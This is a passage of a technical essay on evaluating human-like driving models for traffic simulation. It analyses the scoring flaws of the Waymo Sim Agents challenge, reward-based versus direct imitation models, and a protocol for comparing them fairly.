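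Suppose half the scenes in a dataset have a green light and half a red one, all on otherwise empty roads. A model that drives through red lights exactly as people drive through green ones, and stops at green lights exactly as people stop at red ones, would exactly match the human distributions of speed, acceleration and distance to the road edge over the whole dataset. The bell-curve model of Kuefler and colleagues is a milder, real example, since it ignored traffic but matched most human distributions.

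Comparing distributions separately for each scene would expose this model, because the recorded car stands still at the red light while the simulated cars drive on. Montali and colleagues use this approach, and found that comparisons over a whole dataset had limited sensitivity.

Comparing the distribution of each quantity separately can still mislead, even within a scene. Suppose the car ahead is equally likely to settle at 10 or 20 m/s. People follow 1.5 seconds behind, which is 15 meters at the lower speed and 30 at the higher. A model instead keeps 30 meters at 10 m/s and 15 meters at 20 m/s. Once the cars have settled, the model's distributions of speed and gap match the human ones. Its distributions of acceleration and time to collision also match, because no car is changing speed or closing in. Yet the model follows more closely at the higher speed, where it is only 0.75 seconds behind.

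A joint histogram of speed and gap would separate the two. Doing the same for all nine measures is impractical, because ten bins for each would make a billion cells, and a few dozen rollouts would leave almost all of them empty. An analyst can instead add combinations that seem important, such as the following time, or train a classifier to find differences. The one-step likelihood is less affected by this problem because it scores each action given all of the policy's inputs.

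### The other cars in the simulation

A rollout score also depends on how the surrounding traffic behaves. Montali and colleagues write that replayed cars greatly overstate how aggressive real drivers are, because they never give way, whereas cars that follow the IDM rule give way too readily. Replay therefore penalizes a model for being slower than the recorded driver, as the suspect collisions in Kuefler and colleagues' study suggest. IDM traffic can hide overly aggressive driving, because the car behind brakes when a model cuts into a gap that is too small.

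These effects can change how planners rank. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Hagedorn and colleagues that replaced IDM traffic in nuPlan with a learned model. The study found that IDM had overstated the planners' performance by different amounts, so their order changed.

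The Waymo challenge avoids fixed traffic by having the entrant simulate every road user, so any wrong reaction is the entrant's own error. But each simulated driver interacts only with others from the same entry, and they may share habits that people lack, such as always letting the car on the left go first. Montali and colleagues suggest also testing entries alongside an automated vehicle that the entrant does not control.

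Closed-loop scores also depend on how often the model receives feedback. The Wayformer model in the table scored 0.575 when it replanned twice a second, but 0.338 when it replanned ten times a second, as the 2023 rules required. More frequent replanning probably gave its errors more chances to feed back into its inputs. Under the 2024 rules, on Waymo's *Sim Agents* challenge page, models may run as rarely as once a second and fill in the steps between. An eight-second rollout may then contain only eight decisions, so two closed-loop scores can differ greatly in how much they test recovery from errors.

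### Collision rates below the human rate

Collision rates are easy to compute and easy to reduce. RAIL's penalties reduced collisions and made its weak starting model more humanlike, but a collision penalty made a stronger model, from Bitzer and colleagues, less humanlike. One entry in the 2023 challenge, Collision Avoidance Detour (CAD), sampled new futures whenever the first ones contained a collision.

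If simulated drivers crash less often than people do, a safety test will make an automated vehicle look safer than it is. Suppose the vehicle cuts in dangerously on one merge in 1,000, and the human driver behind fails to brake in time in a tenth of those cases. The vehicle then causes a crash on one merge in 10,000. It would cause none in a simulation where drivers always brake in time. Montali and colleagues warn that discarding futures with collisions can hide crashes that the automated vehicle caused.

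Scoring the gap between a model's collision or off-road rate and the human rate, in either direction, requires a reliable human rate, and recordings are a poor source for one. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse checked 5,000 scenes from the Waymo dataset and found that 4.2 percent of the recorded trajectories contained a collision and 16.3 percent left the road. She attributes these events to labeling errors, because the dataset shows ordinary driving, where crashes are far too rare to produce such a figure. In a separate paper, she gives the best collision rate among leading 2024 entries as about 4 percent, which would look almost the same as the human rate if the raw labels were taken as correct.

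### How the Waymo challenge computes its score

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is the most developed attempt to deal with these problems. Its score works as follows.

1. Simulate the 32 futures from about one second of recorded traffic.
2. For each road user, compute nine features in the simulated and recorded futures. These are speed, acceleration, turn rate and its rate of change, distance to the nearest object, collisions, time to collision, distance to the road edge, and road departures.
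3. For each feature, sort the simulated values into bins and convert the counts to probabilities.
4. Look up the probability of each recorded value, average the logarithms over time, and take the exponential of the result.
5. Combine the nine results with fixed weights, and average over scenes.

With n simulated values in B bins, of which n_k fall in bin k, steps 3 and 4 are

p̂_k = (n_k + 0.1)/(n + 0.1B),

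m = exp[(1/T) Σ log p̂(x_t)],

where x_t is the recorded value at step t. The added 0.1, called smoothing, prevents a probability of zero in an empty bin.

Unlike the one-step score, this likelihood uses probabilities estimated from rollouts, and it covers nine summaries of the behavior instead of the actions.

The table gives an example for one car's speed, using four bins. The recording has 80 steps, so the 32 futures contain 32 × 80 = 2,560 simulated values.

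| Speed (m/s) | Recorded steps | Simulated values | Probability | Loss per step (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 60 | 1,600 | 0.625 | 0.47 |
| 5–10 | 16 | 960 | 0.375 | 0.98 |
| 10–15 | 4 | 0 | 0.00004 | 10.15 |
| 15–20 | 0 | 0 | 0.00004 | 10.15 |

The average loss is (60 × 0.47 + 16 × 0.98 + 4 × 10.15)/80 = 1.06 nats, and the score is e^(−1.06) = 0.35. The four steps in the bin with no simulated values account for nearly half of the loss. If 10 of the 2,560 simulated values had fallen in that bin, the score would have been 0.44.

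An exact copy of the recording would score only 0.50 here. Its histogram has the right proportions (75, 20 and 5 percent), but pooling discards when each speed occurred, so even the most common speed gets a probability of only 0.75. An exact copy scores 0.722 in the challenge for the same reason.

Each future gives only one value for collisions and one for road departures, so each histogram contains 32 values. If an event has a true probability of 2 percent, even a perfect model has a 52 percent chance of producing it in none of the 32 futures. The event's smoothed probability is then 0.1/32.2, or 0.3 percent, the same as for a model that can never produce the event. Only an average over many scenes can distinguish the two models.

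Taking the exponential in step 4 before averaging over scenes has a less obvious effect. For a single car, a collision result is simply the probability that the model gave to what happened, without the logarithm. Gneiting and Raftery's pressure forecasts showed how such a score rewards overconfidence. Suppose people collide with probability c and the model with probability q. The expected result, ignoring smoothing, is

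(1 − c)(1 − q) + cq = 1 − c − q(1 − 2c),

which is highest at q = 0 whenever c is below one half. With c = 0.01, a model that never collides gets 0.990 and the true model 0.980. This part of the score therefore rewards a rate below the human one.

The bias shrinks in scenes with more road users. *RLFTSim* (2026), which fine-tunes traffic models on the challenge score, writes each feature's result as a geometric mean, the exponential of an average logarithm. If that average covers eight cars that collide independently and the human collision rate is 1 percent, a model scores best with a collision rate of about 0.5 percent. As the number of cars grows, the best-scoring rate approaches the human rate.

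### Criticisms and changes since 2023

Cornelisse criticizes several of the challenge's design choices, including its weights. Collisions and road departures make up half of the score she analyzes, and the four motion features only a fifth. The 2023 paper describes nine weights, with those for collisions and road departures doubled. That would give the two only 36 percent of the score, so their influence appears to have grown since then.

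Results from her research group, Emerge Lab, illustrate the effect. The group's *Waymo Open Sim Agent Challenge (WOSAC) benchmark* reimplements the score and applies it to 229 scenes without labeling errors. One of the models learned to drive by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which copies of a program practice with each other.

| Model | Overall | Motion | Interaction | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
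| Copy of the recording | 0.832 | 0.606 | 0.846 | 0.961 |
| SMART, fine-tuned in closed loop | 0.805 | 0.534 | 0.830 | 0.949 |
| Self-play | 0.737 | 0.319 | 0.789 | 0.938 |
| Random policy | 0.485 | 0.214 | 0.657 | 0.408 |

The self-play model's motion score is much closer to the random policy's than to the human recording's, but its overall score is nearly three-quarters of the way from the random policy's to the recording's. The overall score does not depend only on collision rates. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), SMART had the best realism score, 0.755, despite colliding more often than the self-play models.

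Cornelisse also objects that the score counts only whether a future contains a collision. She added artificial collisions to copies of a recording. One collision in each of the 32 futures lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57, while a collision at every step of a single future barely changed it.

Another weakness is that Montali and colleagues designed the score to ignore when things happen. The current version of Waymo's *Sim Agents* page describes histograms "at each step", and *RLFTSim* derives the score that way, but Cornelisse finds that the code pools values across steps. If each step had its own histogram, all 32 copies of a recording would fall in the right bin and score close to 1. Such copies score much lower, which supports the pooled version.

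She tested a policy that copies the recorded trajectories but never collides or leaves the road. On 5,000 scenes that included the labeling errors, it scored 0.72, far below an exact copy. This shows that labeling errors affect the score, but comparing the policy with an exact copy is unfair, because the copy reproduces each error in the scene where it occurs. A model that collided at the same overall rate but in the wrong scenes would gain much less from its collisions, and on a single car it would score worse than a model that never collided. Models can predict some labeling errors, though, such as a parked car whose box already overlaps the road edge at the start.

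The highest possible score also varies by city. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, recorded human driving scored 0.831 in Boston and 0.858 in Singapore. Rounding the human actions to the 256 steps per dimension that the paper's policies use lowered the Boston score to 0.781. That loss of 0.050 is much larger than the 0.003 gap between the carefully tuned cloned version of SMART and the fine-tuned version in the challenge.

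Waymo has revised the score several times. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023) reported 0.5168 for the winner of the 2023 contest. Waymo corrected the collision and road-departure calculations that December, and Montali and colleagues list the winner at 0.645 after the correction. In March 2024, Waymo smoothed the estimates of speed and acceleration, replaced boxes with rounded shapes in the collision check, improved the detection of road departures near overpasses, and recalibrated the bins. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that the rule-based simulator SUMO scored 0.653 on the 2024 version. This score cannot be compared with the 2023 winner's because they come from different versions.

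The 2025 version added a tenth feature, for running red lights, and limited the time-to-collision feature to vehicles. The new feature would directly penalize the model that drives through red lights, but *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives its weight as only 0.05. Waymo's *Challenges* page announces no formal contest for 2026, though the leaderboards remain open.

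None of these revisions deals with weighting, timing or combinations of features, and some researchers now report additional measures. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) compares distributions of behavior and rates of abnormal events over all moving road users, whereas the official score covers only a selected subset of them.

### When resembling the recording is a fault

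Hajieghrary and colleagues raise a different objection, that some closed-loop scores depend on the recorded trajectory. They call a measure log-coupled if its value can change when the recorded trajectory changes while the simulated driving stays the same. One example is a rule that a car must stay within 2.4 meters of the recorded path. Replaying the human's recorded drive always scores 100 on this rule, so no planner can score higher, however well it drives.

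Their proof that such rules do not measure driving quality uses an empty two-lane road. One car follows the recorded path in the first lane. Another makes exactly the same movements in the second. Both drive equally safely, smoothly and legally, but only the second breaks the rule. If a benchmark adds up rule scores c_r with weights w_r, a planner's total falls short of the replayed human's by

Σ_coupled w_r (100 − c_r) + Σ_other w_r (c_r^human − c_r).

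The first sum is the price of taking a different path, and only the second measures how well the planner drives.

One study tested a planner that optimizes a list of driving rules on 150 Waymo scenes with IDM traffic. Compared with the replayed human, the planner scored an average of 10.1 percentage points lower on the two log-coupled rules but only 0.04 points lower on 16 safety and traffic rules. It did worse than that average on some of the 16, including keeping to the speed limit, where it scored 2.3 points lower than the human. The evaluation rules came from the same framework as the planner, so an independent check would be useful.

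The argument is convincing for a planner, because a passenger has no reason to care whether the car chose the same lane as some earlier driver. Cornelisse's complaint about the error-free policy has a similar basis, since she is mainly concerned with policies that should drive well.

A model of human behavior is meant to resemble people, so its score must depend to some extent on recordings of them. Hajieghrary and colleagues want measures that stay the same when any other rule-abiding trajectory replaces the recorded one. Such a measure would give a model the same score whether people usually kept to the first lane or the second, so it could not show which model resembles them. If 95 percent of drivers keep to the first lane, a model that always uses the second is a poor model of those drivers, however safely it drives.

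The dependence should still take the form of a probability rather than a distance. In the lane-change example with even odds, the true model would break the 2.4-meter rule in half of the scenes, while the model that drives between the lanes would never break it because it always stays 1.8 meters from the recorded car.

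## How to compare reward-based and direct models fairly

To take the one-step test, a reward-based model needs a sound way to convert its reward into action probabilities.

### Action probabilities from a reward

Maximum-causal-entropy IRL, the method from which Ho and Ermon derived GAIL, has a standard conversion. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) derives it from an optimization over whole trips. A shorter derivation considers one state at a time.

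Let Q(s,a) be the total that the driver can expect after taking action a in state s, counting both rewards and the bonus for later randomness. In each state, the model picks the probabilities that maximize

Σ_a π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − ln π(a|s)], with Σ_a π(a|s) = 1.

The derivative with respect to each probability is zero when ln π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) plus a constant that is the same for every action. Since the probabilities add up to 1,

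π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), with V(s) = ln Σ_a exp Q(s,a).

With these probabilities, the sum being maximized equals V(s). So V(s) is the most that the driver can expect from state s onward, and

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)],

where the average runs over the possible next states s′. The calculation starts at the end of the trip, where V is 0, and works backward. On long or endless trips, a discount factor multiplies the last term.

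Suppose a driver behind a truck can either follow it, which ends the episode, or move into the passing lane and then overtake or drop back.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing lane | Overtake | 1 | Finished | 1 | 0.881 |
| Passing lane | Drop back | −1 | Finished | −1 | 0.119 |
| Behind truck | Pull out | −0.5 | Passing lane | 0.627 | 0.652 |
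| Behind truck | Follow | 0 | Finished | 0 | 0.348 |

In the passing lane, V = ln(e¹ + e⁻¹) = 1.127, so Q for pulling out is −0.5 + 1.127 = 0.627. Behind the truck, V = ln(e^0.627 + e⁰) = 1.055. Based on the immediate reward alone, the model would pull out 38 percent of the time. Including the value of being able to overtake raises this to 65 percent.

If a recorded driver pulls out and overtakes, the model's negative log-likelihood for those actions is 0.428 + 0.127 = 0.555 nats. This equals V at the start minus the trip's total reward, 1.055 − 0.5, as it always does when the dynamics are deterministic.

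A model can make each trip's probability proportional to the probability of its state changes times the exponential of its reward. Gleave and Toyer warn that this produces a risk-seeking model when the dynamics are random. Suppose following the truck has a reward of 0, while pulling out has a reward of 3 one time in ten and −3 otherwise. The correct Q for pulling out is −2.4, which gives it a probability of 8 percent. The risk-seeking model weights pulling out by 0.1e³ + 0.9e⁻³ = 2.05, against 1 for following, which gives it a probability of 67 percent, as if the driver could choose the outcome. This error matters in traffic because other drivers' reactions are partly random.

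Modelers can learn the reward by maximizing the likelihood of human actions under this policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, r = θ·f, Gleave and Toyer show that the likelihood changes with the weights at the rate

E_H[Σ f(s_t, a_t)] − E_π[Σ f(s_t, a_t)].

At the best weights, the model's rollouts contain, on average, as much of each feature as human trips do. A single fit therefore gives the best likelihood the reward family allows and also matches rollouts to human trips on the chosen features. The match covers only the features the modeler included, and it requires a large recording and a simulator with the right dynamics.

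The scale of the reward also matters, because larger differences in Q make the policy more predictable. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) represents the demonstrator's expertise with a number β and uses π = exp((Q − V)/β), with V = β ln Σ exp(Q/β). In the truck example, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of pulling out from 65 to 73 percent. A modeler can fit β on validation data when the reward has the wrong scale.

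### Continuous paths

For continuous driving, the sum over actions becomes an integral over every path the car could take, which is rarely possible to compute. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, replace the total reward with a quadratic curve around the recorded path. Let u be the list of d action values along the path, g the slope of the total reward there, and H the matrix of its second derivatives. Then

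ln P(u) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ ln det(−H) − (d/2) ln 2π.

The likelihood is high if the recorded path lies near a peak of the reward and the reward falls steeply on all sides. If the reward is quadratic, the formula is exact and P is a bell curve.

The approximation ignores distant alternatives. If passing an obstacle on the left or right is equally good, it counts only the side the driver took, so it gives the recorded path twice its true probability and understates the loss by 0.69 nats. If the other side's reward is 3 higher, it understates the loss by 3.05 nats. Levine and Koltun consider local approximation an advantage for learning, because a skilled driver may execute every turn perfectly on a poor route. But in a comparison, the approximation gives the reward-based model a score that no properly normalized model could get. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) questions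 the approximation's accuracy for complex costs and learns from randomly sampled paths instead. Such samples are enough to train a reward, but a held-out likelihood still requires an estimate of the integral.

Levine and Koltun tested their driving models on behavior rather than likelihood. They learned rewards from 13-second recordings of people driving a simulated car in three styles, then compared the models' paths with held-out human paths. The "aggressive" model averaged 158.1 km/h, compared with 158.2 km/h for the human driver. The "tailgater" model averaged 97.5 km/h, 15 percent slower than the human driver.

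Huang and colleagues replaced the integral with a sum over about 30 candidate paths, partly because they doubted that real drivers' paths are local optima. The score then depends on the candidates. A reward that scores every path equally has a loss of ln 30 = 3.40 nats with 30 candidates and 5.70 with 300. Absurd candidates make a model look better than chance, since almost any reward scores them low. If the recorded path isn't among the candidates, its computed probability can exceed 1.

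One remedy is to make the direct model choose from the same list, using the sum of its log-probabilities for the actions along each candidate in place of the reward. Another is to divide each candidate's weight by the density with which the sampler proposes it. The sum over candidates then approaches the true integral as their number grows, which gives a density comparable with the direct model's.

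### Good samples with a poor likelihood

GAIL and AIRL policies usually output a bell curve for each action, so they need no conversion. However, the curve's width affects both how much the policy explores during training and how closely it matches human variability.

AIRL's reward includes −log π(a|s), a bonus for randomness. Konstantinidis and colleagues wanted varied actions for exploration but found that the variation made simulated cars easy for the classifier to recognize. So they added noise to the human actions when training the classifier, with the same standard deviation as the policy's. If the human's standard deviation is σ_H and the policy's is σ, the altered human actions have a standard deviation of √(σ_H² + σ²), which is larger than σ. This probably pushes the policy toward too much spread in any one state. Their histograms of human and simulated actions overlap well, but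 the histograms combine all situations, so the spread could still be wrong in each one.

Adversarial training can also produce a policy that is too narrow, because it penalizes this much less than likelihood does. GAIL's divergence cannot exceed 2 ln 2, or 1.39 nats, while the expected log loss has no upper limit. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance for PS-GAIL, which is roughly how far probability must move on average to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose human accelerations in some state have a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s². For a policy with half that spread, the Wasserstein distance is 0.12 m/s² and the likelihood loss is 0.81 nats. With a tenth of the spread, the distance rises only to 0.22 m/s², but the loss rises to 47 nats.

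An example from image generation shows how large the effect can be. In *Flow-GAN*, Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017) used an invertible generator, which let them calculate the exact likelihood of any image. They trained the same kind of network by maximum likelihood, by adversarial training with a Wasserstein objective, and by a mixture of both. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. The Inception score is higher when a separate classifier recognizes distinct and varied objects in the generated images.

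| Training | Held-out loss (bits per dimension) | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 3.54 | 2.92 |
| Adversarial | 8.53 | 5.76 |
| Both | 4.21 | 3.90 |

The adversarial model had by far the best samples and the worst likelihood. Its loss mostly increased during training, even on the training images, so it had not just memorized them. The gap of 4.99 bits (3.46 nats) per dimension is about what a bell curve would lose if it had 31 percent of the right width. Grover and colleagues did not establish that width was the cause, and images have thousands of dimensions, compared with two for a driving action. On handwritten digits, the mixed objective beat the other two on both measures, so a model can have both good samples and good likelihood.

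### Refitting the width

The loss of 0.81 nats for a policy with half the human's width applies to each action dimension at each step. For acceleration and turn rate together, it adds up to about 160 nats over a ten-second trip. Yet the policy may know exactly what drivers typically do in every situation. A modeler can check by multiplying all its widths by one number c, fitted on validation data. If z = (a − μ(s))/σ(s) is the recorded action's distance from the policy's center in policy standard deviations, the average loss is a constant plus

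ln c + mean(z²)/(2c²),

which is lowest at c² = mean(z²). The table gives the losses per action dimension before and after refitting.

| Policy's fault | Before (nats) | After (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the human's width | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Half the width, center off by 0.3 human standard deviations | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Half the width, center off by 1 human standard deviation | 2.81 | 0.35 |
| Half the width in half of the states, double in the rest | 0.56 | 0.38 |

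Refitting removes most of the loss when the width is wrong by about the same factor everywhere, but only a third of it in the last row. It cannot correct a policy's failure to predict when people vary more.

The analyst should refit every model, including the cloned one, whose multiplier will usually be close to 1. The rollouts should also use the refitted widths. In the earlier example of a car that moves only sideways, doubling the jitter doubles how far the car strays from the lane center. Reporting the refitted likelihood with the original rollouts would present the best scores of two different policies as the results of one model.

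### What else makes a comparison unfair

The table lists common problems in the studies covered so far, with a remedy for each.

| Problem | Which model benefits | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Only one model trains in a simulator | That model, in rollouts | Add a direct model that trains there too |
| Only one model gets hand-written rewards | That model, on the events they cover | Give them to every simulator-trained model or to none |
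| Networks or inputs differ | Depends on the difference | Use one network, and test every model with and without recent actions |
| One test decides which training checkpoint to use | The model that test favors | Choose once by likelihood and once by rollouts, and report both |
| The training simulator is also the test simulator | Models trained in it | Test in a second simulator with different traffic |
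| One model gets more tuning | Usually the researchers' own | Try the same number of settings for each |

Lu and colleagues combined cloning with reinforcement learning, using a hand-written reward that penalized a car for coming within a meter of another vehicle or the road edge. This reduced failures by more than 38 percent in the hardest scenes, compared with imitation alone. They counted collisions and road departures as failures, the same events the penalties were meant to prevent. They trained and tested the policy with log replay. These choices are reasonable for building a safe car, but the result doesn't show that the policy drives more like a person.

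Giving both models the same inputs does not guarantee a fair comparison either. The car's previous action can improve one-step predictions while making rollouts worse, as with the policies of Kuefler and colleagues, so the shared inputs may favor one test. The choice of checkpoint can also favor one test. Konstantinidis and colleagues kept the model with the lowest position error after ten seconds on validation data, which suits a rollout comparison but may miss the checkpoint with the best likelihood.

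### A direct model trained in the simulator

A third model, direct but trained in closed loop, separates the effect of a learned reward from that of practice in a simulator:

AIRL − cloning = (closed-loop direct − cloning) + (AIRL − closed-loop direct).

Each name stands for that model's score on some measure. The first bracket is the effect of practice and the second is the effect of the learned reward. The deterministic policies of Bitzer and colleagues nearly fit the role of the third model, but that model should output probabilities so that it can also be scored on likelihood. One way to train it is as follows.

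1. Start from a recorded scene and let the policy drive, sampling its actions.
2. In each state it reaches, calculate the action that would bring the car smoothly back toward the recorded path.
3. Train the policy to make that action more probable.
4. Mix in recorded states with their recorded actions, so that the policy also keeps learning from what people did.
5. Restart from a new scene when the car has strayed too far for the recorded path to be a sensible target.

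The third model should get as much simulation as the adversarial one. That can be a lot, since Konstantinidis and colleagues trained AIRL for 10,000 rounds with about 880 simulated vehicles per round, which took 43 hours on one graphics processor.

This model has a hidden reward for staying near the recorded path, as supporters of IRL could point out, and its calculated corrections are not real human recoveries. But the modeler fixes this reward in advance and learns nothing about the driver from it. If AIRL does no better than this model, inferring what the driver wants has not improved the rollouts.

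### Behavior under changed conditions

Defenders of IRL also argue that a reward is mainly useful for predicting what people will do when conditions change, and that neither test measures this. Fu and colleagues favor IRL over direct imitation partly because a reward can be reused in new environments.

In the truck example, suppose traffic becomes so dense that only half of attempts to pull out succeed, and a failed attempt ends the episode behind the truck. With the same rewards, Q for pulling out is now −0.5 + ½ × 1.127 = 0.063, so the reward-based model predicts that drivers will try it 52 percent of the time instead of 65. It can make this prediction without recordings of dense traffic. A direct model trained only on light traffic would probably still predict 65 percent, though one trained on varied traffic could learn the difference.

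However, the prediction is only as good as the inferred reward. Suppose IRL had instead inferred rewards of 1.5 for pulling out, −1 for overtaking and −3 for dropping back. In light traffic, Q for pulling out would still be 0.627 and every action probability would be unchanged. In dense traffic, Q would become 1.063 and the model would predict a 74 percent probability of pulling out. Both sets of rewards produce the same policy in light traffic, so neither held-out likelihood nor rollouts there can distinguish them.

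AIRL's state-only reward is meant to remove this ambiguity. Fu and colleagues prove that a reward that gives the right policy under all possible dynamics must depend on the state alone. In one of the experiments where AIRL did much better than GAIL, they learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, disabled two of its legs, and used the reward to train a new policy for the altered robot. *f-IRL* (2020) describes a successful transfer with a related method, in which the altered robot crawled forward using its disabled legs as supports. Copying the original actions could not have produced this movement, because no healthy Ant had moved that way.

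Later attempts at the same test had mixed results. The *f-IRL* researchers could not match AIRL's published performance. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports failing to relearn walking on an altered Ant, and suggests that the particular leg lengths in the original test may have made transfer easier. Transfer can also depend on the reinforcement learning algorithm. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), rewards learned with PPO transferred better than those learned with SAC.

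The comparison can also be unfair to direct models. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a cloned policy as a baseline but moves it to the new environment without further training, while the reward-based models train there. A direct model could train there too, for instance by learning to follow the original robot's path with the altered body.

Even a perfect result on this test would be weak evidence about people, since the demonstrators were again programs. To support the claim for drivers, researchers would need recordings from before and after a real change, such as a lane closure or a new speed limit. They could infer a reward from the earlier recordings, retrain the model on that reward in a simulator that includes the change, and compare its predictions with what drivers did after the real change. Some drivers might keep their old habits for weeks, and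 a direct model could predict their behavior better.

### A protocol

Konstantinidis and colleagues published only rollout results, but they had nearly everything they needed to report held-out likelihood for both kinds of model too. They trained their cloned policy by likelihood, and their AIRL policy has an explicit density.

1. Train a cloned policy, a closed-loop direct model and a reward-based model, with the same network, inputs and tuning effort.
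2. Keep some sites entirely out of training and validation.
3. On validation data, fit one width multiplier or one β for each model, then freeze the models.
4. Measure the one-step likelihood of each on the held-out sites.
5. Run the same frozen models in closed loop, in at least two kinds of simulated traffic, and measure their error at every horizon from one step to ten seconds.
6. Repeat the training several times with different random starting points, and calculate the uncertainty across sites.
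7. Where recordings allow, repeat the tests after a change in conditions.

Step 5 connects the two tests because a one-step rollout from a recorded state has no time to drift. The table uses the sideways-moving car to show what the full curve adds. It compares the human with Model A, which never steers back, and Model B, whose jitter is too small. Each entry is the KL divergence, in nats, between the human's and the model's position distributions after a given time, averaged over the human's usual starting positions.

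| Time after start | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.005 | 0.058 |
| 1 s | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| 2 s | 0.098 | 0.058 |
| 5 s | 0.23 | 0.058 |
| 10 s | 0.42 | 0.058 |

The ranking reverses after about 1.2 seconds, so A is the better choice for half-second predictions and B for simulating whole trips.

With real drivers, the true distribution is unknown, so the error must be computed from simulated and recorded positions. The average distance between them would favor models that vary too little. The energy score, which is a proper score, corrects for this by subtracting half the average distance between two simulated positions. In the earlier lane-change example with even odds, the true model scores 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9 meters, and the model that drives between the lanes correctly gets a worse score of 1.8 meters.

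Holding out whole locations is a stricter test than the usual split. The INTERACTION recordings that Konstantinidis and colleagues used come from 11 locations, but every location contributes to both training and testing. Leaving out one location at a time would show whether a model has learned how people drive in general or only how they drive at the locations in its training data.

Holding out each site in turn would also give a more realistic estimate of uncertainty. Suppose one model leads another by 0.02 nats per step on average, and the lead varies between the 11 sites with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error of the average lead is then 0.015, and the 95 percent interval runs from −0.014 to 0.054, no matter how many steps each site provides. Even this interval is slightly too narrow, because the models for different held-out sites share most of their training data. Repeating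 the training also matters, especially for adversarial methods; Konstantinidis and colleagues trained seven models of each kind.

If the closed-loop direct model matches the reward-based model at every horizon, the learned reward has added no measurable benefit under the original conditions. Anyone defending the reward-based model would then have to show that it does better in step 7.
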